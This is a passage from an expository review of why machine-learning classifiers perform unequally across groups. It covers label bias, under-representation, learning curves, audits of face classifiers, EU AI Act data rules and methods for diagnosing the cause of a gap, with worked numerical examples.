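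On faces, the remedy slightly increased the gap measured against the recorded labels, from 11.5 to 12.0 points, because correct outlines for women don't match the shrunken ones in the data. A developer who checked the results against those labels would probably have rejected the remedy.

Two simple alternatives did even better than the new decoder in a smaller experiment with 8,000 training images. The gap was 10.7 points with ordinary training and 6.4 with the decoder. Training only on the 2,949 images of men reduced it to 1.3, and further training on a small set of correct outlines (the paper gives both 200 and 1,000 as its size) reduced it to 0.5. The researchers ran each method once, but these differences are large. Discarding the women's images works here because men's and women's faces have similar outlines. It would work poorly for a disease that looks different in the two groups.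 Further training on correct outlines is a more general remedy, and the result suggests that a few hundred may reduce the gap more than an elaborate correction does.

The decoder also depends on a reference group with good labels. When the researchers shrank the outlines for 85% of women and 65% of men, each in one of several styles, the audit did not find errors concentrated in either group, and the decoder reduced the gap only from 8.9 to 7.0 points. Automatic selection can also pick the wrong reference group, because a model may fit one group better when its images are easier. Parikh and colleagues recommend that an expert inspect the labels before choosing.

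### When there is no single right answer

When people disagree about the right answer, as they do about whether a comment is offensive, "correcting" the labels means choosing between them.

Labels are usually decided by a majority vote among annotators, which discards the minority's view and gives the most weight to whichever group has the most annotators. Suppose a comment offends 80% of the group it targets and 30% of everyone else. If the targeted group makes up a tenth of the annotators, on average 35% of all annotators will call the comment offensive, so the majority label will usually be "acceptable".

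In 2022 Gordon and colleagues proposed an alternative called jury learning. Their model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system selects annotators who fit it, predicts their votes and combines them. In the example, drawing half the jury from the targeted group raises the expected share of "offensive" votes to 55% and changes the comment's label to "offensive", even though the comment and everyone's opinion of it stay the same.

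This requires data that record who gave each rating, with enough ratings per person to learn from. If only a few annotators come from a group, the model's predictions of how that group would rate will be unreliable. Choosing jurors by demographic group may also miss important differences between annotators, since their beliefs mattered more than their race in ratings of the anti-Black posts that Sap and colleagues studied.

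Some models of individual annotators assume that there is one correct answer and learn each annotator's typical errors. Parikh and colleagues tried one on outlines in images. It needs several annotations per image to work properly. With only one per image, and with groups used in place of individual annotators, it reduced the gap on faces only from 10.7 to 10.1 points. Such a model suits tasks where one answer is right, but if it were applied to offensiveness, it would treat a minority's sincere judgement as a mistake.

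People have to decide whose standard should count, because no algorithm can. For a moderation system, the platform that will remove the comments should decide, after consulting both the people targeted by abuse and those whose posts the system might wrongly remove, such as speakers of African American English. For a medical classifier, clinicians need to agree on a diagnostic standard before anyone labels the data. If nobody makes the choice openly, the developer still makes it by hiring a particular set of annotators and counting their votes. Predicting each annotator's labels separately would at least let a platform see how many of its decisions depend on whose standard it uses.

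## What happens when a group is rare in the training data?

A classifier can do badly for a group because the training data contain few of its members, even when everyone accepts the labels. More examples, labelled to the same standard, should then help, though how much depends on how closely the group's cases resemble everyone else's. Experimental results differ on how often rarity does serious harm.

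### Noise, bias and variance

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* gives exact definitions of noise, bias and variance by imagining that a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random sample. For any case, the main prediction is the one that most of these models make. Variance is the share of models that depart from it. Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best possible one, and noise is the chance that even the best prediction is wrong. For group a,

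average error_a = N_a + B_a + V_a

and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N_0 − N_1) + (B_0 − B_1) + (V_0 − V_1)|

Suppose that, in two groups, 80% of patients with certain symptoms are ill. The best rule calls them all ill and is wrong for 20%. In the group with plenty of training data, 95% of the models learn this rule, so the average error is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%. In the rare group only 60% of the models learn it, and the average error is 44%. Most models make the best prediction in both groups, so neither has any bias, and the patients are equally unpredictable. The gap of 21 points comes from variance. (For yes-or-no predictions, the formula gives noise less weight as variance rises, because a model that departs from the best rule is right about the patients for whom that rule is wrong.)

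Rarity can also increase bias. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best cut-off was 1 for one group and 2 for the other. The model couldn't distinguish the groups, so it used 1.08 for both, because nine tenths of the data came from the first group. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave the cut-off at 1.08. Growing the whole dataset fixes the erratic predictions that come from having few examples of a group, but not the bias towards the majority that comes from the group's small share of the data.

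### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error falls as the number of training examples n grows. For many kinds of model it roughly follows

error(n) = α n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks with more data, at a rate that depends on β. The floor, δ, is the noise plus any bias that unlimited data would not remove. Each group can have its own α, β and δ.

Suppose the error rate for each of two groups is 0.10 + 2/√n, where n is the number of training examples from that group. If one group has 400 examples and the other has 10,000, their error rates are 20% and 12%. Enough new data for the smaller group would close this 8-point gap. Another 1,200 examples would cut the smaller group's error by 5 points, but the larger group's by only about 0.1.

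Now raise one group's floor to 16%, perhaps because the signal is weaker in that group.

| Examples from the group | Error with a floor of 10% | Error with a floor of 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20.0% | 26.0% |
| 1,600 | 15.0% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

When both groups have the same number of examples, the gap between their error rates stays at 6 points however large the dataset gets. One measurement of a group's error isn't enough to tell which curve the group is on. A group with the lower floor has an error of 20% with 400 examples, and a group with the higher floor has the same error with 2,500. Quadrupling the data would reduce the first group's error to 15%, but the second's only to 18%.

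*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* applies these ideas to three datasets, with a different result in each.

The first task was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model missed 38.8% of the men who earned that much and 44.8% of the women who did. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%. Based on the fitted curves, the gap would be about 4 points with unlimited data. The false positive rate was 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. The predicted gap with unlimited data was almost the same, at about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would hardly change it. One estimate of the noise was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women.

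The gap was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the available variables explain men's pay in these jobs better than women's. If so, classifying managerial jobs more finely might help more than adding records.

The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. The rarest groups did not always have the highest error. Hispanic patients had the lowest, although they were only 3.4% of the data and white patients were 70.8%. Among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that training on more patients might not reduce it for every group. The researchers recommend adding information such as laboratory results.

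In the third case, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of which were about books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which would mean the gap came from having fewer reviews of women's books. These floors are hard to believe, since they imply that with enough data, a model could predict ratings almost perfectly from a review's text, and the researchers warn that floors are difficult to estimate. In a more convincing, direct experiment, the researchers fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the same number. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

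### Faces, and what happened after an audit

The best-known evidence that the number of training examples matters comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify a face as male or female. The test used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

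They also examined two public collections that developers used to test such systems. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one collection and 7.4% in the other. A system could fail for nearly all of these women and still score above 90% on either collection.

Those were test collections, so they don't show what the companies trained on. A later retest is better evidence. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and auditors ran the test again on the same photographs, which they had not shared with the companies. The gap in error rate between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, so the improvement at the other three was probably not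 just general progress in the field.

Because the photographs were the same, most of the original gap at Microsoft and Face++ must have been reducible. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) note in *Representation Matters* that companies responded to the audit by collecting more data for the groups they had served badly, and that overall accuracy often rose too. But nobody outside the companies controlled what else changed between versions, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of the data alone.

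### How to divide a training set

Rolf and colleagues asked how a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between groups. They extend the learning curve with a term for the whole dataset, because examples from one group can help another:

error_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of examples from group g, and n is the total. If σ_g is zero, only the total matters and the group's own share is irrelevant. If τ_g is zero, other groups' examples contribute nothing. The division with the lowest average error over the population gives each group a share proportional to

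(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ_g is the group's share of the population. When groups differ only in size, this gives small groups more than their share of the population, because each extra example is worth more where there are few.

Suppose a group is 10% of the population, the budget is 10,000 examples, and both groups follow the earlier curve, 0.10 + 2/√n_g.

| Examples from the smaller group | Its error | Larger group's error | Population average |
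|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (proportional) | 16.3% | 12.1% | 12.53% |
| 1,877 (lowest average) | 14.6% | 12.2% | 12.46% |
| 5,000 (equal) | 12.8% | 12.8% | 12.83% |

The average hardly changes from row to row, but the smaller group's error falls by 3.5 points. A developer who watches only the average would see little reason to prefer one division over another.

Rolf and colleagues also found, in experiments on five datasets, that average error stayed flat across most mixes of groups. One task was to decide whether a photograph showed something that travels by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. Average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. For skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%. Even where the average was stable, the error for each group could change considerably.

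In the curves fitted to the animal and vehicle photographs, a group's error depended almost entirely on how many training examples came from that group. The total number of examples mattered more in the datasets of book reviews, online courses and census records. The individual estimates are imprecise, but this difference helps explain a later dispute about how much representation matters.

The curves are less useful for planning. In a simulation with book reviews, the researchers fitted them to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then used them to decide how to split a larger dataset between the genres. On average, this gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than an equal or proportional split, without raising average error. But for a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews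 were in the pilot.

More data can even make a classifier worse. Leaving out 7,401 skin images from a single study, all of them benign, raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Does under-representation matter less than people think?

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, argue that researchers put too much emphasis on how rare a group is. They used five datasets of tabular records and two of medical images. In the training data, they removed 20%, 80% or 100% of a disadvantaged group, or relabelled the same percentages of its positive cases as negative. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times.

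They also trained a second classifier to predict the group from the other inputs, which measures how well those inputs act as proxies for the group. The table gives the gap in true positive rate (the advantaged group's rate minus the other group's) and, in the last column, the second classifier's AUC.

| Dataset and grouping | Unaltered | Group removed | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | AUC for predicting the group |
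|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Income (Adult), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Reoffending (Compas), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Employment (Folktables), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Credit risk (German), age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
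| Chest X-rays (NIH), sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing a group completely increased the gap by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight rows. Even in the income data, where removing all the women raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, keeping a fifth of them left it at 0.09.

Relabelling every positive case is a more drastic change than removing the group, because it teaches the model that nobody in the group is positive. The 20% column is a fairer comparison. Across the eight rows, this milder label bias widened the gap by an average of 0.06, while removing the group widened it by about 0.01.

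Proxies made label bias worse. The four rows with an AUC above 0.9 have the four largest gaps when all positives are relabelled, which matches the earlier results for medical images. In the income data, relabelling did less damage after the researchers removed the features that best revealed a person's sex.

Ceccon and colleagues add that, when 20% of positives are relabelled, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight rows. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, so the results are a reason to be cautious about adding badly labelled data, not a rule for when to exclude a group.

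The experiments support the ranking of causes for these datasets, but there are several reasons not to extend it to all classifiers.

Most of the datasets are tables, and the results above for tables come from logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per feature. If more education goes with higher income among both men and women, a model can learn this from men alone. In the extended learning curve, most of the drop in the rare group's error then comes from the other group's examples.

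Some of the groups are also too small to test precisely. The credit data cover about 1,000 people, a tenth of whom were in the test set. That leaves about 11 creditworthy applicants aged 25 or under for measuring that age group's true positive rate.

The experiments are also limited because they only removed examples. People with the two darkest skin types make up 14% of the skin-condition data, and the gap was 0.09 with their images and 0.11 without them. This could mean that training didn't require their images, or that there were too few to make much difference. Adding several times as many would distinguish between these explanations. Fine-tuning on a more balanced set of skin lesions closed such a gap in experiments by Daneshjou and colleagues.

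The test sets were unbiased only in that they were random samples of the original data. They still contained any label bias already in the arrest or X-ray records.

The results might well be different for faces and speech than for census records. The features that help to classify a face may change with skin tone and hairstyle, and a word sounds different in another accent. Examples from people outside the group would then be a poor substitute for examples from the group. The seven datasets don't test this prediction.

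### When other groups' examples can stand in

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) offer a way to predict when a group's share of the training data will matter. They first trained a model on a random sample of the data, then continued training it on eleven equal-sized sets, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They did this for chest X-rays, skin lesions, online comments and handwritten digits, and divided each dataset into groups in many ways.

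The effect of a group's share of the training data on accuracy for that group varied widely. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether all or none of the additional training images were of older patients. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it had not trained on any of them. The usual explanations did not account for these differences. Groups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the first model performed poorly, did not consistently gain more from a larger share.

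A better predictor was how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal features, when the comparison is between cases with the same label. The researchers measure this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups in the probability that a case's features fall in any given region. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is at most ε for each label, and two versions of a model differ only in a last layer trained on different mixes of groups, then

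|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

The clearest example is a task of telling even digits from odd ones. When the groups were red and green digits, colour had no bearing on the task, and the model generalised to a colour missing from the additional training data. When the groups were instead digits above and below five, which look different, accuracy on either group dropped sharply as its share of the data fell. The distance between those two groups was 0.17, about twice the distance between the colours.

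The theorem alone is weak evidence here, because a distance of 0.17 allows a change of 34 points. The correlation between distance and sensitivity is stronger evidence. It held across the datasets, including when the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch. To test cause and effect, the researchers pushed the groups' features closer together during the first stage of training. This cut the distance by about 13% and removed the effect of the group's share, but that effect was already tiny.

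A model may need few examples from a group, even one it can easily recognise, if what it is looking for appears much the same in other groups. Sex is almost always visible in a chest X-ray, but if fluid around the lungs looks much the same in men and women, a model can learn to find it in women from images of men. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large pretrained chest X-ray models, balancing the data by sex or race made little difference, but balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the imaging procedure raised average accuracy across groups by about 3 percentage points.

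This explains much of the disagreement about representation. A group's share matters most when its cases look different to the model from other groups' cases with the same label, which is close to what a manifestation difference means. But the measure depends on how researchers define the groups. Even if the balance between white and non-white patients doesn't matter, the share of a small ethnic group within the non-white category still might.

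### Balanced data can still leave a gap

A classifier can be less accurate for one group even when all groups have the same number of training examples, because that group's cases may be harder to classify. Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, can widen this gap.

Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured this by comparing two accuracy gaps between groups. The first is the gap when a separate model is trained on each group, and the second is the gap when one model is trained on both. The amplification factor is the second gap divided by the first. For example, if separate models score 90% and 85%, and a shared model scores 89% and 83%, the gap grows from 5 points to 6 and the factor is 1.2.

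The test used pairs of image categories, some easy to tell apart and some hard, with equal numbers of each and no link between group and label. The amplification factor was 1.19, give or take 0.12, for ResNet-18, a widely used image model, and close to 1 for a wider version of it. For LeNet, a much older and smaller network, the factor was 0.84, but LeNet was also less accurate overall. Amplification peaked early in training, so developers who stop training early, a common way to avoid overfitting, may widen the gap.

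They then trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from face photographs, with equal numbers of images and the same spread of ages for each racial group. Accuracy was lowest on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another group, the accuracy gap was larger than separate models would have produced. For faces labelled white, the shared model's gaps were smaller than expected. On the Dollar Street photographs of household objects, a shared model also widened the gaps between the poorest quarter of homes and the rest. That result is less clear because the researchers didn't match the kinds of object across incomes and trained only a last layer on top of an existing model.

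A factor of 1.2 means five sixths of the gap would exist even with separate models. Simplicity bias therefore accounts for a small part of these gaps, and most of the rest comes from how difficult each group's images are for that type of model.

### Remedies for rarity

Collecting more examples from the group is the only remedy that directly adds the missing data. It can help even after the group has as many examples as the others. When Bell and Sagun added faces labelled Black until that group had about 1.6 times as many images as any other, the gap between it and every other group narrowed. Drawing the group's existing images twice as often during training also narrowed the gap, but by less. Repeating images gave the group more weight in training than adding new ones did, so the new images probably helped more because of what they contained.

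Resampling and reweighting can correct a compromise that favours the majority, such as the cut-off of 1.08, but they can't add information. If a group has 400 examples, repeating each one ten times won't reduce its error as much as data from 4,000 different people would. It can also make the model depend more on the peculiarities of those 400. In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting and group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss, helped most when one group was very rare, but they helped less than a better division of the data between groups. Reweighting had little effect on models of income and course completion, and made predictions of book ratings worse.

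Pretraining on wider data helps by reducing the number of examples needed from a group. Kunwor and colleagues found, for instance, that a model that already represents many kinds of skin disease needs fewer labelled images of a new one. But the wider data must cover the features that matter for the group. A pretrained model may also still represent groups differently. The two large chest X-ray models separated patients by age and sex more than the smaller task-specific model did, possibly because a general-purpose model has to represent more of what is in an image.

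The quality of synthetic examples depends on the data used to train the generator. A generator trained on the same 400 people mostly recombines features already present in their data. One trained on wider data can add information, such as how a lesion looks under different lighting. But if it learned inflammation mainly from light skin and adds the same redness to dark skin, the classifier will learn the wrong sign. Developers therefore need real examples from the group to check whether synthetic ones have helped.

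Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can subject a group to more surveillance or bypass its consent. When examples are scarce, those used for training can't also be used for testing. Ceccon and colleagues recommend reserving scarce data for testing, because training on it improved their models little. If a classifier's error rate for a group is 20%, a test on 100 people estimates that rate to within about 8 percentage points, and a test on 400 to within about 4. A developer with only a few hundred examples should keep enough for testing to detect a serious gap, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a remedy had worked.

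### What European law asks for

Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act sets rules for the data behind "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for hiring or judging creditworthiness. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will be used on, and reflect the setting where it will be used. Providers must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. If other data would not be enough for this purpose, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity under strict safeguards.

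Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The article doesn't require equal numbers of examples from every group or say how many are enough. That is sensible because the value of a group's examples varies so much, but it leaves providers to decide how many are adequate. The duties on errors and bias matter as much as the duty on representation, because a dataset with the right proportions can still have biased labels.

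Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile to make such checks more concrete. It would accompany a dataset and record three measurements:

- The representation difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. In the employment data, where 89% of people are white, it is 0.78.
- The separation difference is meant to detect label bias. It measures how much better a model ranks positive cases above negative ones when the positives come from the advantaged group, averaging a comparison within each group and one across groups.
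- The proxy measure is the AUC of a classifier that predicts the group from the other features.

When the researchers added one kind of bias at a time, the matching measurement usually changed and the other two stayed fairly stable. The profile also gave some indication of which remedies would help. It showed strong proxies in the income data grouped by marital status, where removing the strongest proxy reduced the gaps considerably, and weak proxies in the employment data, where removing the strongest one hardly reduced the gaps at all.

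But the measurements can't establish a cause. The representation difference can be 0.78 whether the smaller group has 110 people or 110,000, although learning curves depend on that number. The separation difference also rises if the signs of a condition are fainter in the disadvantaged group, or if the condition is less common there and the model gives the group's members lower scores. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that numbers alone may not be enough to distinguish biased data from data that accurately record a real difference between groups, and they set no thresholds for unacceptable bias. For now, a provider can use the profile to decide which datasets to examine more closely, but not to determine whether they comply with Article 10.

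## How can one tell which cause is at work?

Suppose a classifier for a lung disease is 90% accurate at hospital A and 80% accurate at hospital B, and half the patients at each hospital are ill. Any of three causes could produce this gap:

- The disease is fainter at hospital B, perhaps because its patients have their scans earlier. If the bell curves for ill and healthy patients are 2.56 standard deviations apart at hospital A and 1.68 apart at hospital B, the best possible cut-offs are 90% and 80% accurate.
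- Doctors at hospital B record a quarter of their ill patients as healthy. The model gets 90% of ill and 90% of healthy patients right at both hospitals. But when it correctly flags a patient whom the doctors missed, the test counts an error, and measured accuracy at hospital B falls to 80%.
- The training data include few patients from hospital B. If the error rate is 0.08 + 2/√n, it is 10% for hospital A with 10,000 patients and 20% for hospital B with 280.

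If the problem is how the label appears, the remedy is a better measurement. If it is how the label is annotated, the remedy is new labels, and if it is too few examples, the remedy is more patients. A developer cannot tell from the two accuracy figures which remedy to choose.

### Why data alone are not enough

Jones and colleagues argue in *No Fair Lunch* that, for any training dataset, there are opposing causal explanations that fit it equally well. Here is an invented example, with 100 patients from each hospital.

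| | Hospital A, labelled ill | Hospital A, labelled healthy | Hospital B, labelled ill | Hospital B, labelled healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the scan | 16 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| No shadow | 4 | 72 | 3 | 73 |

One explanation is that 20 patients in 100 are ill at both hospitals, but doctors at hospital B missed a quarter of the ill patients. The other is that every label is right, and the patients differ. In that case, only 15 in 100 are ill at hospital B, and 14% of its healthy patients have a shadow, compared with 10% at hospital A, perhaps because old scars are more common at hospital B. Both explanations match the counts exactly, so even a million more patients in the same proportions would not show which is right.

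If the doctors missed patients, the developer should correct the labels. If the labels are right, the model should learn that a shadow is weaker evidence of disease at hospital B. Deciding between these explanations requires new information. An expert could re-examine the 12 patients at hospital B who have a shadow and a healthy label. About four of them would be ill if the doctors missed patients, and none if the labels are right.

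Data can still rule explanations out. For instance, if a group's error keeps falling as its training examples increase, at least some of the original error was reducible. Jones and colleagues accept that statistical tests may be enough in fields where datasets share a common structure and the sources of bias are obvious. They think medical images vary too much in equipment, patients and diagnostic practice for such tests to be enough.

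### Three steps

Jones and colleagues suggest that developers reason about a gap in three steps. The first is to identify whether the disease looks different between the groups, whether it is more common in one group, or whether similar patients receive different labels. The second is to use the earlier questions about biology and medical ethics to judge whether the difference should persist where the model will be used.

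The third is to choose a metric and a method. If the difference is fair, ordinary training is probably suitable, and the model may even need the group as an input. Developers can then use metrics that take the labels as they are, such as a comparison of true positive rates. If the difference is unfair, the method depends on its kind:

- For a difference in prevalence, collect more data, resample, or train the model to ignore the group.
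- For a difference in appearance, collect better data.
- For a difference in annotation, relabel everything under one policy, or make strong assumptions about the errors.

For unfair differences, they recommend maximising performance in each group and monitoring metrics, such as demographic parity, that don't rely on the recorded outcomes being correct.

The steps leave out under-representation and treat one difference at a time. Real datasets can contain fair and unfair differences together, and Jones and colleagues knew of no method for images that handles both.

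### Three tests and what they should find

For the first step, a developer can work out what results to expect from each cause and then check for them. The table does this for the gap between the two hospitals. It lists a weaker signal separately from one that takes a different form, because the two behave differently.

| Test | Weaker signal | Signal in a different form | Wrong test labels | Too few examples |
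|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert relabels a test sample | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap closes | Gap stays |
| Add training examples from hospital B | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap shrinks |
| Train a model on hospital B alone | Gap stays | Gap shrinks, given enough examples | Gap stays | Gap stays or grows |

Relabelling should come first because the other tests rely on the labels. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label bias as fundamentally unobservable in purely observational data. The expert should relabel a random sample from both hospitals without seeing the old labels or the model's predictions. If wrong test labels are the only problem, accuracy at hospital B should rise to about 90%. With 200 patients, chance would move that figure by only about 4 percentage points either way.

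A biopsy or a later outcome is a better check than a second opinion, because the expert may share the original doctors' habits. Even if bad labels caused the gap, it may remain after relabelling the test data, because a model trained on bad labels may really be worse for the group. The developer should therefore check both the model's accuracy and how often the expert disagrees with the old labels at each hospital.

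A learning curve for the smaller group tests for under-representation. If error is still falling as examples are added, more examples should help. If the curve is flat, the signal may be weak, the labels wrong, or the model too simple. A curve can also look flat if the developer adds patients from both groups in the same proportions as before. The developer can also train several models on different random samples and see how often they disagree about each group's patients. More disagreement about hospital B's patients would suggest high variance, and so too few examples.

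A model trained on one group alone doesn't have to compromise to fit the majority group as well. Larrazabal and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data for chest X-ray classifiers. Even models trained only on women did worse on women than on men for some diseases, such as a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* takes this as a sign that the task can be intrinsically harder in one group, and suggests that breast tissue may obscure the lungs.

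The physiological explanation is now in doubt. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias (2023)* examined the effect of breast tissue directly. According to *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications (2024)*, the later experiments suggest that the gaps in two widely used datasets come from factors specific to those datasets, not from physiology. A model trained only on women still learns from the peculiarities of the women in its dataset, including their ages, their mix of diseases and the errors in their labels.

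The test can mislead in other ways. A model trained only on the group usually has fewer examples, so a fair comparison needs a model trained on the same number of patients from the other group. Bell and Sagun found that difficulty also depends on the type of model, so a group that is hard for one network to classify may be easier for another. Other groups' data can also be more useful than the group's own. In a study of Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, a larger share of women in the training data slightly improved results for both women and men, even though the number of men fell. This can happen when the same rule suits both groups but one group's data are less noisy.

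### Comparing like with like

Another approach is to compare similar patients and see whether the gap remains. Suppose that X-rays are either clear or unclear, and that at both hospitals the best possible model is right for 95% of clear images and 70% of unclear ones. If 80% of images are clear at hospital A and 40% at hospital B, the model is 90% accurate at A and 80% accurate at B. This ten-point gap exists even though the model treats similar images identically and can't be improved for either hospital.

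Pfohl and colleagues show that this is normal. They then ask which difference between the groups explains a gap, meaning that the gap disappears once both groups have the same distribution of inputs, labels or model risk scores. The answer depends on how the groups differ and on whether the model uses group membership.

| How the groups differ | What explains the gap if the model does not use the group | What explains it for the best model that uses the group |
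|---|---|---|
| Different inputs, but the same input carries the same risk (covariate shift) | Inputs; also risk scores, if the model is the best possible | Inputs or risk scores |
| Different prevalence, but the condition looks the same (label shift) | Labels | Risk scores |
| Same prevalence, but the condition looks different (presentation shift) | None of the three | Risk scores |
| Same inputs, but the same input carries a different risk (outcome shift) | None of the three | Risk scores |
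| A combination | None of the three | Risk scores |

Label shift is a prevalence difference, and presentation shift is a manifestation difference. The table has no row for an annotation difference because Pfohl and colleagues assume that the labels are correct. An annotation difference would look like an outcome shift in the data, because similar images would receive different labels.

The last column can't separate one cause from another. A score of 30% from the best model that uses the group means a 30% risk in every group, so risk scores explain the gap in every row. Matching on them is still a good way to check that scores have the same meaning across groups.

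To run the test for group a and a chosen variable V (the inputs, the labels or the scores), the developer first trains a second model to estimate P(A=a | V), the probability that a case belongs to the group. Every case in the whole population then gets a weight proportional to that probability, which gives the population the group's distribution of V. The test statistic is

T_a = (average performance in group a) − (weighted average performance in the population)

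Suppose we take 100 patients from each hospital in the example and match on image quality. Hospital B has 40 of the 120 clear images, so each clear image gets a weight of 1/3. It has 60 of the 80 unclear images, so each unclear image gets a weight of 3/4. The weighted population has 40 clear and 60 unclear images, and accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. This equals the accuracy at hospital B, so T is zero and image quality explains the gap.

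Now suppose that 80% of images are clear at both hospitals, but the model gets only 85% of clear and 60% of unclear images right at hospital B. Its accuracy there is still 80%. The weighted population now scores 85%, so T is −5 points and image quality doesn't explain the gap. (The difference is 5 points, not 10, because the population includes hospital B.)

Pfohl and colleagues checked their table on simulated data, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each situation, and the results generally matched it. For models that didn't use the group, matching on inputs removed the differences under covariate shift, and matching on labels removed them under label shift. Giving the model the group as an input improved predictions in every situation except covariate shift, as long as the other inputs didn't already reveal the group.

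They also used California census records, divided by race and ethnicity, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. For income, the inputs explained more of the differences in performance, and adding race and ethnicity to the model helped only a little. For insurance, the inputs generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with similar records thus seem to have different chances of public insurance depending on their group, though the reason can't be determined from the records.

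Under-representation may explain one result. The same income score meant something different for people in the "Other" category than for everyone else. Adding group membership as an input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the "Other" group poorly because it was relatively rare.

### What can fool a matched comparison

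A badly fitted model can pass this test. Suppose more training data would raise accuracy on unclear images from 70% to 85%. The current model still treats similar images identically at both hospitals, so T is zero when the developer matches on image quality. The mix of images "explains" the gap, even though more data would raise accuracy at hospital B by 9 percentage points. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish poor fit, including poor fit caused by under-representation, from error that would remain in the best model.

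Matching on inputs also fails when the inputs reveal the group. With chest X-rays, for instance, few men have images that resemble a woman's. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of women, so the method compares women with themselves, and T is close to zero whatever the cause. The method is therefore much better suited to tables of records than to whole images, although developers can still match images on a few recorded features, such as age or the angle of the X-ray.

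Finally, the data may not represent the people on whom hospitals will use the model. In one simulation, negative cases had an 80% chance of entering the dataset in both groups, but positive cases had a 50% chance in the first group and a 25% chance in the second. A true risk of 50% would then appear as 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model could fit these data perfectly and still underestimate risk, more so in the second group. A developer who didn't know how the cases had been selected couldn't detect the problem from the selected data.

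### Dividing a gap between several causes

A gap often has more than one cause, and a developer wants to know how much each contributes. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies (2024)* compares this to an old problem in economics. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition splits a pay gap into a part that comes from differences in, say, experience, and a part from different pay for the same experience.

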